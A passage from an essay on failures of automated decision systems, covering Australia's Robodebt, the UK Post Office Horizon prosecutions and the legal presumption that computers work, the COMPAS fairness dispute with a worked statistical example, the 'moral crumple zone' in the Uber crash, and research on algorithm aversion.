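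The scheme ended only after a legal challenge reached the Federal Court, which in 2019 declared a debt based on averaging unlawful. A settlement of A$1.2 billion followed in 2020, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts, according to The New Daily (2023). In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", according to JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023).

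The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.5 billion over five years. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* puts the cost to government agencies alone at A$971 million. But while the scheme was running, each false debt that somebody paid looked like a saving, and managers have little reason to look for errors that bring in money.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

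The Post Office began introducing Horizon to its branches in 1999. Independent subpostmasters ran most of these branches, and the Post Office interpreted their contracts as making them liable for almost any shortfall in their accounts. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office relied on Horizon's figures to demand repayment from subpostmasters, and often to prosecute them.

Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon. There were 90 convictions in the preceding 11 years, most of them after the Post Office began using the system in 1996. The average rose from about 8 a year to more than 50. An increase this large was a reason to test Horizon before blaming hundreds more people, even though a new accounting system might have revealed thefts that had gone unnoticed.

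Many subpostmasters reported unexplained shortfalls, but each saw only one branch, and some say the helpline told them nobody else had the problem. The Post Office and Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, could compare branches. Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, concluded that Post Office employees "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors, according to Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”*.

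In December 2019, after 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office, the High Court found that faults in its Horizon accounting system could cause false shortfalls in branch accounts. Courts began overturning convictions, and in May 2024 Parliament passed an Act that quashed most of the rest. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. Its chair, Sir Wyn Williams, thought there was a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves because of Horizon. The Post Office Project's *Inquiry Report 1* (2025) notes his finding that many of the postmasters who died during the inquiry had not received full compensation.

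English criminal law made the fault harder to expose. Until 2000, prosecutors who used computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and criminal courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. The presumption saves time, because few trials would benefit from an expert's report on every till and telephone bill.

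A defendant can rebut the presumption that software worked properly by showing that it may have malfunctioned. The prosecution must then prove that it worked, according to the Expert Witness Institute. But subpostmasters had no access to Fujitsu's records of known errors, and the Post Office, which brought many of the prosecutions itself, often failed to disclose what it knew. The error records became important evidence in the subpostmasters' own lawsuit.

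There is also a statistical problem with presuming that a computer was right because it usually is. If 10,000 branches each balanced their accounts once a week, using software that wrongly reported a shortfall one time in 10,000, the software would produce about 52 false shortfalls a year. If theft caused another 52, half of all reported shortfalls would be false, although the software was right 99.99 percent of the time. Prosecutors bring only the shortfalls to court, so the software's overall reliability is weak evidence of a particular defendant's guilt.

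The British government now accepts in *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* that Horizon exposed a flaw in the presumption. It asked for views on reform between January and April 2025 in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Any change would cover evidence that software generates, including AI output, but not material that a device merely records. In September 2026 the consultation's web page still listed no outcome.

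In *A framework to update the Common Law presumption*, Thimbleby (2025) wants to go further and regulate digital technology and its developers. A narrower reform requiring prosecutors to disclose a system's known faults before relying on its output would still help defendants.

### A fault that no single case reveals

A subpostmaster knew whether she had stolen the money, but a defendant whom COMPAS scores as likely to reoffend can't tell from her own case whether the program treats one group worse than another. In 2016 ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked whether police arrested them again within two years. According to figures that Taddeo quotes, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of the black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23 percent of the white defendants who did not reoffend.

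Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. A judge who reads a score does not know who will reoffend, so she needs to know how often people with that score reoffend. On this measure, black and white defendants were similar. Of those rated as higher risk in ProPublica's data, 63 percent of black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants reoffended.

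Both sides' figures were right. The two measures conflict when one group reoffends more often than the other, as an invented example shows:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| People the program flags | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 350 (70%) | 210 (70%) |
| Flagged people who do not reoffend | 150 | 90 |
| Share of all non-reoffenders flagged | 30% | 13% |

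Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the program flags 70 percent of the reoffenders in each. But the program is more than twice as likely to flag a person who will not reoffend if she belongs to group A.

In general, let *b* be the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend and *d* the share of reoffenders whom the program flags. The share of non-reoffenders it flags is then

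*b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *d*

If *v* and *d* are the same for two groups but *b* is not, the share of non-reoffenders who are flagged must differ between the groups, unless the program never flags anyone wrongly. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in 2017. In ProPublica's data, *b* was about 51 percent for black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. A developer could equalise the rates of false flags, but then either flags would be correct more often in one group than in the other, or the program would find a smaller share of the reoffenders in one group.

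The mathematics does not show that COMPAS was fair. The data record arrests, not crimes, so if police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the difference in *b* comes from policing. The mathematics also does not determine which measure matters more. A person who would not have reoffended has good reason to care about false flags, and a judge about what a score predicts.

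An organisation that tracks only one of the two measures can miss a large difference in the other. DWP, for example, compared how often officials refused flagged requests from UK and non-UK nationals, a measure similar to Northpointe's. To learn how often its model flags honest people in each group, DWP would need to review random samples of requests from both.

### Nobody to take over and nobody to answer

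An office can stop a faulty system more easily if people can do the work while it is being repaired. After years without supervision, there may be nobody left who can. The small-claims office would need thousands of people to replace its program, and those it could find may have lost the skill to judge a claim without it. Its managers might then keep using the program long after discovering the fault, because stopping payments altogether would do more harm.

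Accountability can weaken in the same way. By the time someone finds an old fault, the people who approved the system may have changed jobs, and each may have been responsible for only a small part of it. The law may not cover the case either. Australian police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not investigated the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The government is now considering an offence of failing to prevent serious harm by an AI system.

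When responsibility is unclear, it often falls on whoever was closest to the machine, which protects the system and the company behind it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* quotes her 2019 argument that a human operator can bear "the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when a complex system fails.

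In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, and that Uber supervised its drivers poorly and had programmed the car to delay emergency braking, relying on the driver to act. The driver deserved some of the blame, but Uber had given her the kind of monotonous watching that people do badly and had no good way of ensuring that she did it.

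Elish's argument rests on a few accidents, which can't show how common the pattern is. Edmond Awad and colleagues found some support for the argument in experiments published in 2020. When a human driver and an automated car shared control and both made mistakes, participants blamed the human more.

Subpostmasters were in a similar position, since they were closest to Horizon when its figures were wrong. The threat of blame also helped hide the fault. Some subpostmasters covered false shortfalls with their own money, and others signed accounts they knew to be inaccurate so that they could open the next day. The Post Office's records then showed these branches as balanced, and some of those who had signed were later convicted of false accounting. An organisation that punishes the nearest person for every error can expect fewer reports of errors, so it will take longer to find the faults behind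 them.

### The harm of refusing a better system

People can also do harm by rejecting a system that would make fewer mistakes than they do. Suppose officials make 10,000 decisions a day and get 1.5 percent wrong, while a program would get 0.5 percent wrong. Each day of delay in using the program leads to 100 extra bad decisions. Over two years, that adds up to 73,000, twice as many as the program would make in that time.

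This harm is harder to see than Robodebt's. If a hospital declines to use screening software that would have found a woman's cancer, she has no reason to suspect that the decision affected her. Radiologists in the Swedish mammography trial found more cancers with AI support, so a screening programme that rejects such software probably misses some cancers that will cause harm.

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves estimated in 2017 how many lives might be lost by waiting for better self-driving cars. In most of the futures they modelled, releasing the cars when they were 10 percent safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect. The result depends on assumptions about how quickly people would adopt the cars and how quickly the cars would improve. Somebody also has to establish that the cars are 10 percent safer, which takes a great many miles of driving.

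Psychologists call the tendency to reject an algorithm even when it outperforms people *algorithm aversion*. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported it in five experiments in 2015. In some of them, participants could earn money by accurately forecasting how well business students would do. They chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, usually their own. Participants who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even if they had seen it outperform people. They seemed to lose confidence faster in the model than in a person who made similar mistakes.

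In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people gave more weight to the same advice if they believed it came from an algorithm instead of a person. Most of their participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, which may partly explain why they gave its advice more weight. The preference weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security experts gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, and their estimates were less accurate as a result.

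A 2025 meta-analysis by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues pooled 163 studies and found that people tended to prefer AI only if they thought it was more capable than humans at the task and did not think the task required attention to individual circumstances. This would explain why somebody might accept a program that detects fraud but refuse one that gives therapy. The same person could also rely too heavily on one system and too little on another, so a general campaign to raise or lower trust in AI would probably correct one mistake and worsen the other.

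Telling people that a program beats the alternative may not be enough to get them to use it, since Dietvorst's participants avoided the model even after seeing it perform better. In a second set of experiments, published in 2018, he and his colleagues let some participants adjust the model's forecasts. These participants were considerably more likely to use the model, even when they could change its forecasts only slightly. Their adjustments could make a forecast worse, but these participants still did better on average than people who had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged or reject them, because more of them used the model.
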